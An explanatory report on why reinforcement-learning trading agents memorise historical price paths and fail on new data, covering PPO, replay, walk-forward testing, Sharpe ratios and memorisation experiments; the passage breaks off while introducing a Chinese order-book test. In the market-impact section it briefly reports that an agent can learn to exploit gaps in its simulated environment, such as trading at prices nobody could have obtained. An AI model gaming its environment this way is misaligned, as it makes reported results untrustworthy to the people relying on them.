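# Why reinforcement-learning trading agents fail on new market data, and how far synthetic data helps

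## How a trading agent learns from recorded prices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that actions with high scores become more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs to beat human champions at Go and robots to walk over rough ground. They have also applied it to investment, where the program is a trading agent that decides how much of each asset to hold.

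Trading agents often earn high returns on the price history used to train them but little or nothing on later prices. One proposed remedy is to train them on artificial price histories as well as the real one. The way agents are trained helps explain why they fail and what this remedy could change.

*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) traces reinforcement-learning trading to *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (Moody and Saffell, 2001). Moody and Saffell trained a trading system directly on its own results, without the usual first step of forecasting prices.

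### The agent and its environment

A trading agent might divide an investor's money between a stock fund and a bond fund. It can change the split each day at the close of trading, and it pays a transaction cost on the amount it trades.

The *state* is what the agent observes before it acts. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, splits the state of its currency-trading task into a market state and an agent state, and the same split works here. The market state might hold the last 60 daily returns of both funds and some measure of recent volatility. The agent state is how the money is currently divided, which matters because changing it costs money.

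The *action* is the new split. The *reward* is the score for the day, in the simplest case the portfolio's return minus trading costs. Suppose the agent holds 60% stocks and 40% bonds and moves to 80% and 20%. It sells bonds worth 20% of the portfolio and buys stocks worth 20%, so it trades 40% in total. If trading costs 0.25% of the amount traded, the move costs 0.10% of the portfolio. The 0.25% rate comes from *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025), which describes it as fair for traditional brokers and large institutions. If stocks then rise 1% and bonds fall 0.2%, the new split earns 0.76% before costs and 0.66% after them, compared with 0.52% for the old split.

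A trading agent must choose each action before it sees the prices that determine its reward. In the code of *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a study of deep reinforcement learning for stock portfolios, an action chosen at the close of day *t* earns the return of day *t*+1. If the agent could earn day *t*'s return after seeing day *t*'s close, it would appear to perform very well on recorded prices but would be useless for real trading.

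The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. An *episode* is one run of the agent from the first day of a price history to the last. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten days away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

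### How training changes the policy

Most of the agents in this report learn by a *policy-gradient* method. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent can hold 40%, 60% or 80% of its portfolio in stocks. For each state, the network outputs a probability for each of these three choices, and early in training the probabilities are all near one third. The agent runs through a series of days, picks its actions at random according to the probabilities, and records the states, its actions and its earnings.

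A second network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward the agent normally collects from a given state onward. The difference between what the agent actually collected after an action and what the critic expected is the *advantage* of that action, written Â. Averaged over the *T* recorded days, the policy gradient is then

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

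where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. In words: if the choice of 80% stocks turned out better than expected, shift the parameters in the direction that makes 80% stocks more probable in that state. If it turned out worse, shift them the other way. The size of the shift grows with the size of the surprise. Because one network serves all states, a shift made for one Tuesday also changes what the agent does on other days that look similar, and that is the only route by which it can learn something of use later.

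Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the version that appears most often in the studies discussed here. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from each batch of recorded experience, since a single update wastes most of it. Plain policy gradients tolerate this badly and can change the policy so much that it collapses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio *r* between an action's new probability and its probability when the batch was recorded, and maximises

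$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

If an action turned out well and had a probability of 0.50, clipping with ε = 0.2 means that raising its probability above 0.60 does not improve the objective any further. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

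Clipping restrains the change in probabilities per batch but doesn't limit the total change, because the agent then records a new batch and the comparison restarts from the updated probabilities. After several hundred batches, a probability can rise from one third to nearly one.

The advantage also reflects both skill and luck. If a surprise announcement lifts stocks, an agent that happened to hold 80% stocks gets a positive advantage for that allocation. In a card game this hardly matters, because the next deal is different and the luck averages out.

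### Historical replay

In most trading research, the agent trains repeatedly on the same file of past prices. The environment steps through the file one day at a time, showing the agent that day's data, taking its action and updating its account. When the file ends, the environment returns to the start. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, call this market replay and contrast it with interactive simulation, in which artificial traders react to the agent's orders. They note that replayed prices hardly respond to the strategy, and that nobody can be sure the artificial traders behave like a real market.

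Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give the formal version. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) They separate a part of the state that the agent controls, *x*, from outside inputs that it cannot affect, ξ:

$$x_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\xi_t),\qquad \xi_t\ \text{independent of}\ a_t$$

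For the two-fund agent, *x* is the split of the money, ξ is the pair of fund returns, and *f* is arithmetic. Unlike medical or driving data, a recorded sequence of returns can therefore be used to calculate exactly what *any* policy would have earned on it, including policies that nobody tried at the time.

The difficulty lies in what the calculation estimates. Sinclair and colleagues prove that the true value of a policy is its average value over all the input sequences that the world might produce:

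$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[V^{\pi}(\xi)\right]$$

If the training data consist of *N* independently drawn sequences, the average over them approximates the true expected value when *N* is large. But a market supplies only one sequence of prices. Cutting it into shorter pieces gives more sequences, but they are still few and hardly independent, and replaying the same recording does not increase *N*.

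In a robot simulator, by contrast, additional training steps bring situations that the robot has not met before. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers in thousands of parallel simulations with randomised dynamics, rough terrain and sudden pushes. *MorFiC* (2026) trained four-legged robots for 400 million steps in 4,096 parallel simulations, with ground friction drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.25 and a shove every 15 seconds. The robot's own movements also determine what it meets next, so if it stumbles left, it has to recover from that stumble.

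When recorded prices are replayed, an agent can train for millions of steps on relatively few distinct trading days. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026, first presented at a 2023 workshop), Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues trained PPO agents to allocate money among cash and the sector indices of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Each round of training lasted about 7.5 million steps but used only five years of daily prices, or 5 × 252 = 1,260 trading days. Ten copies of the environment ran side by side for about 600 episodes each, so the agent passed over the same 1,260 days about 6,000 times. PPO then went through each recorded batch 16 times, so every trading day entered the gradient calculation roughly 96,000 times.

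Sood and colleagues say they used ten copies partly to get more diverse experience. The diversity came from the agent's random choices, since all ten copies replayed the same prices. The researchers also began training in each new window with the best agent from the previous one, and the windows overlapped by four years. A year such as 2010 fell into five successive windows, so the successive agents replayed it about 30,000 times in total.

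Karzanov and colleagues describe the same condition in their environment, where the agent meets nearly identical trajectories in each episode. They regard this as a serious risk because an agent can learn which days were good for stocks without learning how stocks behave.

Replay also omits *market impact*, the movement in price that a large order causes by using up the available buyers or sellers. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) criticises many earlier studies for leaving it out and offers environments that include its cost. The omission is harmless for a private investor moving modest sums between two large funds, but not for a big fund. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, add that an agent can learn to exploit such gaps in its environment, for example by trading at prices nobody could have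 obtained at the time.

### Training, validation and test periods

An agent can do well on its training prices for reasons that may not hold on new ones, so researchers divide history into consecutive periods. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) gives three periods separate roles. The model fits its parameters on the *training* period, the researcher compares settings and candidate models on the *validation* period, and the *test* period serves only to measure the result. Validation results somewhat overstate performance because the researcher used them to choose the best model and settings, so only the test period counts as out-of-sample data. The *generalisation gap* is performance on the training period minus performance on the test period.

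A single test year may be unusual, so in *walk-forward* testing the researcher moves all the periods forward and repeats the training and testing. Sood and colleagues trained on 2006–2010, validated on 2011 and tested on 2012, then shifted every period by a year at a time, for ten tests ending in 2021. They trained five agents per window from different random starting points, 50 in total. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) uses shorter windows, with 252 days of training and then 63 of testing, and gets 34 tests from ten years of data.

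The training window can slide, dropping its oldest data at each step, or expand to include all the data so far. Karzanov and colleagues chose a sliding window because with an expanding one the agent trains repeatedly on the earliest years and often overfits to them.

Walk-forward testing prevents the agent from using future data, but it still tests on only one history. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) points out that a method can fit the particular order in which events occurred, and a researcher who runs many backtests and reports the best is using the test years as another validation period.

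### Measures and benchmarks

The usual measure of success is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Suppose the two-fund agent earns 0.05% a day on average, cash earns 0.01%, and the standard deviation of the daily returns is 0.8%. The daily ratio is

$$\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.8}=0.05$$

The size of a Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the period over which returns are measured, so a daily ratio can't be compared directly with an annual one (Gundersen, 2022, *The Sharpe Ratio*). Analysts usually annualize the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of periods in a year, so a daily ratio of 0.05 becomes 0.05 × √252 ≈ 0.79. Morningstar, the fund-research company, multiplies its monthly ratios by √12. The rule assumes that one day's return is unrelated to the next day's.

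Even a plainly reported Sharpe ratio can mislead. Sood and colleagues give 1.17 for their agents and 0.68 for mean-variance optimisation, the classical method that computes the best portfolio weights from average returns and covariances estimated from recent prices. These figures are averages of yearly ratios, which calm, profitable years pull up because their ratios are very high. Dividing the average annual return by the average annual volatility instead gives about 0.97 and 0.45, so the agents still have the higher ratio. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists other common errors, including ignoring how few observations the ratio is based on.

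The Sharpe ratio is calculated over a whole period of returns, so it is awkward as a daily reward. Sood and colleagues reward their agents with the *differential Sharpe ratio*, which measures how far the latest return moves a running Sharpe ratio up or down. Moody and Saffell had already trained agents with it in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*.

*Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and recovers to 130 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, even though it ended 30% higher. In the comparison by Sood and colleagues, the agents had a higher Sharpe ratio, but the worst drawdown in any test year was 33% for both methods.

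*Turnover* is the share of the portfolio traded at each rebalancing. Conventions for measuring it vary. Sood and colleagues count purchases and sales separately, so selling everything and buying something else scores 2. By their count, the earlier move from 60/40 to 80/20 scores 0.4. An agent that traded that much every day at the same 0.25% cost would lose more than a fifth of its money to costs in a year. Their environment charged no trading costs. Their agents traded less than the mean-variance portfolio did, so costs would probably have lowered the results of both and widened the gap between them.

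An agent's return should be compared with the returns of simple strategies. *Buy and hold* buys the assets once and keeps them. *Equal weights* gives each asset the same share and periodically restores those shares. The *60/40* portfolio keeps 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds. None of these strategies involves learning, and an agent that cannot beat them after costs has no obvious use. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing complicated allocators with equal weights, the market portfolio and a policy of not trading, as well as with other learned models. They also warn that an agent that can only buy will make money in a rising market whether or not it has learned anything. In the three test periods that Karzanov and colleagues used, before, during and after the pandemic, the 60/40 portfolio returned 5.6%, 10.5% and −2.6% a year. An agent with a steady 5% annual return would have trailed it in the first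 two periods and beaten it in the last.

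## Theory: how an agent can memorise one price path

An agent that earns high returns in training and nothing afterwards may have fully solved its training problem. But that problem covered only one price path, and investors care about future paths.

### One path and many paths

Let ξ be a price path and J(θ; ξ) the total reward that a policy with parameters θ earns on it. Historical replay searches for the parameters that do best on the recorded path:

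$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\,J(\theta;\xi^{\text{hist}})$$

An investor would prefer the parameters with the highest true value, averaged over the distribution 𝒟 of all the paths that the market could produce:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[J(\theta;\xi)\right]$$

*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022) compares these two objectives for simple trading rules with a few adjustable settings. The formulas are the same for a neural network, except that θ has thousands of entries.

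If someone fixes a policy before looking at the path, its result on that path is a fair estimate of its expected performance: sometimes too high, sometimes too low, and right on average. The estimate stops being fair once the same path has helped to choose the policy. Any training result is the sum of the policy's expected performance and its luck on that path, and maximising the sum rewards luck as readily as merit. Averaged over paths,

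$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}J(\theta;\xi)\right]\ \ge\ \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta;\xi)\right]$$

so the best training result tends to exceed what even the best policy can expect to earn. A more flexible network can only make the left-hand side larger, because it has more ways to be lucky.

A sailing problem from Sinclair and colleagues shows how badly one observation can mislead. A sailor must pick a route before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which has a probability of 0.49, route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. In a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. Route 1 therefore averages 74.5 units and route 2 averages 26.5. But a sailor may have the record of only one trip and correctly work out how long each route would have taken that day. If the wind was westerly, as it is 51% of the time, the sailor will choose route 1 because it would have been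 1 unit faster that day, even though it is 48 units slower on average.

How many recorded paths would be enough? Sinclair and colleagues prove a bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and paths of *T* steps. Suppose training finds the policy with the best average over *N* independent paths, out of |Π| candidates that include the optimal one. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy falls short of the optimal one by no more than

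$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

At *N* = 1 the bound is larger than *T*, and no policy can fall short by more than *T*, so the bound guarantees nothing for a single path. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, about 2,100 independent paths are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of *T*. If the candidates include every possible sequence of bets on a rise or a fall over 1,260 days, there are 2¹²⁶⁰ of them, and the same guarantee requires about 175,000 independent paths of five years each.

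Learning from one path can succeed even when the theoretical guarantee is empty, as Sinclair and colleagues found in a hiring problem. An employer sees candidates one at a time, each with one of four levels of ability, and can hire 60% of them. A method that trained on a single recorded sequence, using the best choices in hindsight, came within 3% of the optimal policy. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, fell about 25% short on sequences of five or ten candidates, but only 4% short on sequences of a hundred. The policy saw only the rounds left, the places left and the current candidate's ability, and each level of ability can come up many times in a sequence of a hundred candidates.

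### A table from day to action

Market observations hardly ever repeat exactly. The agent trained by Karzanov and colleagues observes 19 numbers, of which 15 describe the market: recent returns and volatilities of three portfolios and three market indices. The other four are its own current allocation and the trading cost. The market numbers are continuous, so in practice no two days have the same ones. Even if each of the 15 were rounded to "high" or "low", there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, compared with 1,260 trading days in five years of data. The market numbers tend to move together, so days resemble each other more than this count suggests, but a network that sees the unrounded numbers can still tell them apart.

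Suppose that on one day in the training data the 19 numbers took certain values and stocks rose 2% the next day. Each time the agent holds 80% in stocks on that day, training makes that choice more probable, because the same 2% rise follows in every replay. In a live market, similar numbers would sometimes precede a fall, and the negative advantages would make the choice less probable again. In a replay, only other days with similar numbers can do this, and their effect shrinks as the network gets better at telling days apart. In the limit, the policy is a table that lists the best action for each day, where the indicators identify the day.

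A small network can represent such a table. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can assign any chosen outputs to *n* points, each described by *d* numbers. For 1,260 days described by 19 numbers each, that is 2,539 parameters. An ordinary small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has more than 5,000, though the proof is for a different design.

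They also showed that training finds such solutions in practice. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs whose labels had been replaced with random ones, which left no real pattern to learn. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.8% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. Networks fitted pure noise images faster than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another. Yet when the same network was trained on the true labels, it classified up to 89% of new images correctly, so a network that can memorise its training data does not necessarily do so. Photographs have strong patterns that it can learn instead, but any patterns in daily returns are weak.

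Reppen and Soner (2020), in *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance*, work out what memorisation means for investment decisions. They consider networks trained on *N* fixed paths, none of which has the same value as another on the same date. As the network grows, they prove, its best training result approaches

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sup_{a_1,\dots,a_T}J(a_1,\dots,a_T;\xi^{n})$$

This is the average profit of someone who sees each path in full before choosing any action. The network never receives future prices as an input, but its parameters have absorbed them during training, so on the training paths it trades as if it knew them. With only one path, the condition about different values holds automatically. Reppen, Soner and Tissot-Daguette (2022), in *Deep Stochastic Optimization in Finance*, add that a large enough network can do this with any fixed training set. If the network's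 size stays fixed and the number of paths grows, the training result and the expected result converge.

Reppen and Soner measured the effect in an artificial market where the observed returns did not help predict later ones. The best policy was to ignore them and always hold the same amount, so anything else the network learned was noise. The network had three hidden layers of ten units and trained on 100,000 paths, stopping as soon as results on separate data got worse. With 10 observed numbers, the gap between results on training paths and fresh paths was 1.5% of the optimal result. With 100 numbers, it was 24%. Extra inputs also add parameters, which explained part of the increase, but a 10-number network with as many parameters as the 100-number one had a gap of 4%. After 200 passes through the data without the stopping rule, the 100-number network scored 30% above the theoretical optimum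 in training, while its results on fresh paths collapsed. With the stopping rule restored and twenty times as much data, the gap fell to about 1%.

### Memorising a random walk

A random walk shows how much an agent can appear to earn by memorising one price path. Suppose each day's return is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The agent can hold one unit long, which gains when the price rises, or one unit short, which gains when it falls.

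An agent that has memorised the direction of every day in the training data earns the absolute value of each return. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so the agent gains

$$1\%\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\%\ \text{a day}$$

or about 200% a year without compounding. Its annualised Sharpe ratio is about 21.

On a fresh path it expects nothing. Sun and Lyuu give the proof. Let *q* be the position held over day *k*, ε the price change on that day and ℱ the price history before it. Then

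$$\mathbb{E}\left[q_k\,\varepsilon_k\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[q_k\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k\mid\mathcal{F}_k]\right]=0$$

because the expected change is zero whatever happened earlier. The argument covers any rule fixed beforehand, including one with a stop-loss, which closes a position after a certain loss. It fails on the training path because training has already used ε to set *q*.

Trading costs turn an expected profit of zero into a loss. On a fresh path, the memorised table's choice each day is effectively a coin toss, so the agent reverses its position on about half the days. Each reversal trades two units, so the agent trades one unit a day on average. If each unit traded costs 0.1%, it loses an average of 0.1% a day, or about 25% a year. The yearly result has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so roughly one fresh year in eighteen would still show a profit by luck.

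A Sharpe ratio of 21 would make any researcher suspicious, but an agent that has only partly memorised the price path can look like a good, believable strategy. If it gets the direction right on 55% of training days, and is as likely to be right about large moves as small ones, it gains about 0.08% a day before costs. That is 20% a year with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, yet its expected profit on new prices is still zero.

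### Market context and private state

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, ask how much market data an agent needs to avoid this. They study trade execution, the task of selling a given number of shares within a given time at the lowest cost. Their framework, offline reinforcement learning with dynamic context, keeps the split between market state and agent state but calls the first the *context* *c* and the second the *private state* *s* (here the shares and the time that the agent has left). The agent's action *a* affects only the private state:

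$$P(c',s'\mid c,s,a)=P(c'\mid c)\,P(s'\mid c,s,a)$$

The rules for the private state are simple, and a simulator can apply them any number of times. The context, however, comes from a fixed set of sequences recorded beforehand ("offline").

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the amount of context data. Suppose there are *C* possible contexts and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to estimate the value of every action in every situation with an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of observed context transitions of at least the order of

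$$\frac{C\,\log(C/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\,\epsilon^{2}}$$

where γ is the discount factor. The data requirement thus grows slightly faster than the number of contexts, and every added indicator multiplies that number.

The proof uses an artificial market in which some contexts give a reward of 1 at each step until they end. Each of these contexts has one of two probabilities of continuing, and the algorithm has to find out which. Watching one context reveals nothing about the others, so the algorithm must observe each one many times. An algorithm that knew which contexts were alike could sort all the contexts into six groups and pool the observations within each group.

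This leads to the second theorem. Suppose that each context belongs to one of *X* underlying types, with *X* much smaller than *C*, and that the agent knows which context belongs to which type. Then a number of transitions of the order of

$$\frac{X^{2}\,\log(X/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^{4}\,\epsilon^{2}}$$

is enough. The algorithm in the proof simply counts how often each type follows each other type. Zhang, Duan and colleagues explain the gain through a context that occurs once in the data. Without the types, the best estimate of its value rests on the single future that followed it. With them, the agent can average over the futures of all similar contexts, and much of the luck cancels out.

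A rough estimate can use the 32,768 high-or-low combinations from above as the contexts, and nine types, made from three levels of trend and three of volatility. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible value and the unknown constants set to 1, the first formula gives about 440 million transitions and the second about 4 million. The compact description cuts the data needed by a factor of about a hundred, but 4 million trading days are still more than 16,000 years. The second formula gives an amount of data that is enough, so less may also be enough, but the formula gives no reason to think that a few years would be.

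Neither theorem quite describes a trading agent. The first applies to discrete contexts and to the worst case. With continuous indicators, *C* is infinite and the formula becomes meaningless, although a network can then generalise between similar observations. The theorem also concerns value estimates, which matter less than decisions. In the market used for the proof, rewards depend only on the context, so every action is equally good and even very poor estimates would not reduce the agent's reward.

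Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, partly close this last gap. They measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over *K* episodes by not following the optimal policy. If the uncontrollable part of the environment has *S* states, then for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of √(*SK*). Their algorithms match this dependence on *S* and *K*. The number of private states hardly matters, because the agent can calculate from one observed price change what every possible holding would have earned. It therefore does not need to explore by trying different trades, but it must still learn about the market state by state. Maran and colleagues also assume discrete states, and each of their *K* episodes is a fresh draw from the market.

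The second theorem of Zhang, Duan and colleagues assumes that the algorithm already has a list of market types, which is the hardest part to obtain. Traders have no such list, and a wrong one could group together days that call for opposite actions. The theorem also lets the algorithm request as many continuations as it likes from any context, whereas historical data contain only one continuation of October 2008. A generator of synthetic paths could supply more, but they would be only as good as the model behind them. Real data from further back may not help either, as the researchers point out, because older markets may have behaved differently. They therefore train networks to find a compact description of the market. In their experiments, an ordinary agent did learn to sell nearly everything at the highest price of a training path.

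### Four causes of the same test result

An agent can have a Sharpe ratio of 2 on the data used to develop it and close to 0 on the test period for several reasons. It may have memorised the training path, the researcher may have picked the luckiest of many agents, the market may have changed between the two periods, or the prices may never have contained anything to exploit. These causes can occur together, as they did for the random-walk agent, which memorised a path that contained nothing to exploit.

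If an agent is memorising, more passes through the same data, more indicators or a bigger network will improve its training result but leave its test result unchanged or worse. A researcher can also adapt the random-label experiment of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues by keeping the indicators in place, shuffling the returns that follow them and training the same network again. Shuffling breaks the link between the indicators and the returns. If the agent still earns about as much in training as before, the original training result was not evidence that it had found a pattern.

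A trading rule can be selected by luck even if it is far too simple to memorise anything. Sun and Lyuu simulated an 800-day random walk and tested a rule that buys or sells on a certain day of each month and closes the position some days later. They tried 26,460 combinations of the rule's four settings. The combination that did best over the first 400 days had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 in that period and about −1.02 over the remaining 400. Distinguishing luck from memorisation requires the results of all the attempts. If a network memorises, nearly every training run does well on the training data, whatever its random starting point, whereas if the winner was lucky, the typical attempt earned about nothing even in the period used for the choice.

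The results of neighbouring settings can also suggest whether a strategy has fitted noise. When Sun and Lyuu tried a rule based on two moving averages on a random walk, the best pair of window lengths made four trades, and nearby pairs did poorly. On an artificial series with a real pattern, the best pair made 19 trades, and nearby pairs also did well. Statistical methods can estimate how high the best of many worthless strategies should score.

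If an agent fails because the market changed, it learned a real pattern that later disappeared. It should therefore do well on stretches of the training period that the researcher withheld from training, and fail only on later data. An agent that memorised would fail on the withheld stretches as well. These stretches need a gap on both sides, because an indicator that averages 60 days of returns would otherwise carry information across the boundary. It also helps to train agents on different windows and check whether they all stop working around the same date, and whether retraining on data from after that date restores the profit.

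If the prices contain no signal, the agent fails on the withheld stretches, just as it does when it memorises prices instead of learning a real pattern. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by making memorisation harder, for instance with more independent paths, fewer indicators or a smaller network. The result on unseen data should then rise if memorisation was hiding a real pattern, whereas if there was no pattern, the training result falls towards zero and the result on unseen data stays near zero. Because the agent may also learn too poorly to find a real pattern, the researcher should add an artificial pattern of realistic size to the prices and check that the agent learns it.

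Even then, a very weak signal is hard to distinguish from no signal. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over *y* years is roughly 1/√*y*, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of test data before its expected result is two standard errors above zero.

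## Controlled experiments on memorisation

With real prices, nobody knows how much an agent could have earned without hindsight, so a poor test result is hard to diagnose. In an artificial market, the researcher sets the strength of the pattern and can generate any number of price paths. The researcher can then vary the amount of data while keeping the agent and the task the same.

### Selling on artificial prices

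Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on a simplified version of trade execution. At each step the price moves by a constant drift α plus a random shock:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\alpha+\sigma\xi_t$$

where σ is the volatility and ξ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The agent sees the last 30 price changes and then decides what share of its holding, *a*, to sell at each of the next 30 steps. Its score is the discounted average price it obtains minus the discounted average market price:

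$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{30}\gamma^{k-1}\left(a_k-\tfrac{1}{30}\right)p_k$$

where *k* numbers the 30 selling steps. The discount factor γ is about 0.977, so money received at the last step counts about half as much as money received at the first. Selling an equal share at every step scores exactly zero.

Unlike a pure random walk, this market has a persistent drift that the agent can learn to use, although the shocks are unpredictable. In the plotted examples, the volatility is 1.5 and the drift ranges from −1 to 1. The average of 30 price changes estimates the drift with a standard error of 1.5/√30 ≈ 0.27, which is small enough to tell a strong rise from a strong fall. The agent should wait if the price is rising fast and sell at once if it is falling.

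Zhang and colleagues trained a basic agent and three variants on 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 samples, with five runs of each. The table gives the average training score and, after the slash, the average score on evaluation data.

| Agent | 100,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.856 / 1.829 | 2.539 / 1.605 | 4.034 / 1.408 |
| Two-number bottleneck | −0.002 / −0.002 | 0.006 / −0.001 | 0.320 / 0.414 |
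| CATE | 1.714 / 1.700 | 1.774 / 1.734 | 2.032 / 1.601 |
| CASH | 1.802 / 1.803 | 1.833 / 1.808 | 2.158 / 1.956 |

As the training data shrank, the basic agent's training score more than doubled and its evaluation score fell. On a training path, the agent can profit from the drift, which it can estimate and which new paths also have, and from the positions of the random peaks, which nobody can know in advance. To exploit the peaks, the network has to link the 30 price changes at the start of each path to the step at which that path later peaked. With 1,000 samples it can do this for many paths, so the training score rises well above what the drift could provide. With 100,000 samples it would need to store a hundred times as many links, and paths with similar beginnings peak at different steps. The best it can do then is follow the drift, which also works on new paths.

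The memorised links lower the evaluation score because they still affect what the agent does on new paths. If a new path begins a little like a training path that peaked at step 12, the agent sells a large block at step 12, even if the new path is rising and it should wait. The selling schedules of the basic agent trained on 1,000 samples have sharp spikes of this kind.

However, the growth in the generalisation gap, from 0.03 to 2.63, overstates the damage because it came mostly from a rise in the training score. The evaluation score fell by only 0.42. The agent had memorised a great deal but still learned most of what there was to learn about the drift. Real daily returns have much weaker patterns, so an agent that lost a similar amount on them might have no profit left after trading costs.

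In the table, CASH scored higher in evaluation with 1,000 samples than any agent did with 100,000, although more data should not hurt performance. The evaluation paths may have differed between the three sample sizes. If so, comparing agents within a column is safer than comparing sizes along a row. In the last column, the basic agent scored 28% lower than CASH.

### Encoders that predict the future

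Zhang and colleagues propose two remedies, CASH and CATE. Both give the policy fewer details by which it could recognise a particular path. A separate encoder network condenses the market observations into a few numbers, and the policy receives only these numbers and its own private state.

In the artificial market, drift and volatility describe the price process completely, so an encoder that keeps two numbers should be enough. The researchers first tried a plain bottleneck, an encoder with two outputs that learned together with the policy from the reward alone. With 10,000 or 100,000 samples, it did no better than selling equal amounts at every step. With 1,000 samples, its average evaluation score was 0.414, with a standard deviation of 0.88 between runs, so at least one run probably learned something and others nothing. Memorisation can't explain this failure, because the training scores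 were just as bad. The generalisation gap was therefore almost zero, which shows that a small gap is not evidence of skill.

CASH (Context Aggregation with Hand-crafted Statistics) trains the encoder to predict statistics of future prices. For each moment in the training data, the researcher calculates these statistics from the prices that followed. The encoder learns to predict them from what was observable at the time, using squared error as the loss. The researcher then freezes the encoder and trains the policy on its predictions by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the artificial market, the targets were estimates of the drift and the volatility.

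The choice of targets matters because only some features of the future are predictable. Present data give some information about the rough direction of prices and their volatility over the next half hour, but very little about the exact minute of the highest price. An encoder trained on predictable targets gains less from storing the details of individual paths.

CATE (Context Aggregation with End-to-end Training) is for cases where nobody knows which statistics to choose. It adds a second encoder, which sees the future during training and produces its own statistics. If *c* is the present market observation and *c′* the future one, the total loss is

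$$\left(\phi_\theta(c)-\phi_\vartheta(c')\right)^2+L_{\text{RL}}\big(\phi_\theta(c)\big)+L_{\text{RL}}\big(\phi_\vartheta(c')\big)$$

The first term makes the two encoders' outputs similar, so that the statistics stay predictable from the present. The other two are ordinary reinforcement-learning losses, one for a policy using the present encoder and one for a policy using the future encoder. The last term keeps the statistics useful for trading. Without it, both encoders could minimise the first term by always outputting zero. After training, the agent needs only the present encoder. In the artificial market, the researchers used a simpler version, in which a decoder is trained to reconstruct the future prices from the encoder's two numbers.

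With 1,000 samples, CASH scored 2.158 in training and 1.956 in evaluation, while CATE scored 2.032 and 1.601. The gap between training and evaluation was about twice as large for CATE, probably because its two numbers still contained some of the noise. With 100,000 samples, both did slightly worse than the basic agent, as is usual with a regulariser when data are plentiful. CASH also had an advantage that no trader has, because its designers had built the market and knew which two numbers governed it.

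### One hundred Chinese stocks

The second test used real order-book data for the 100 most liquid stocks on China's domestic exchanges. An order book lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. A seller can place a *market order*, which trades immediately at the best available prices, or a *limit order*, which sets a minimum price and may never be filled.

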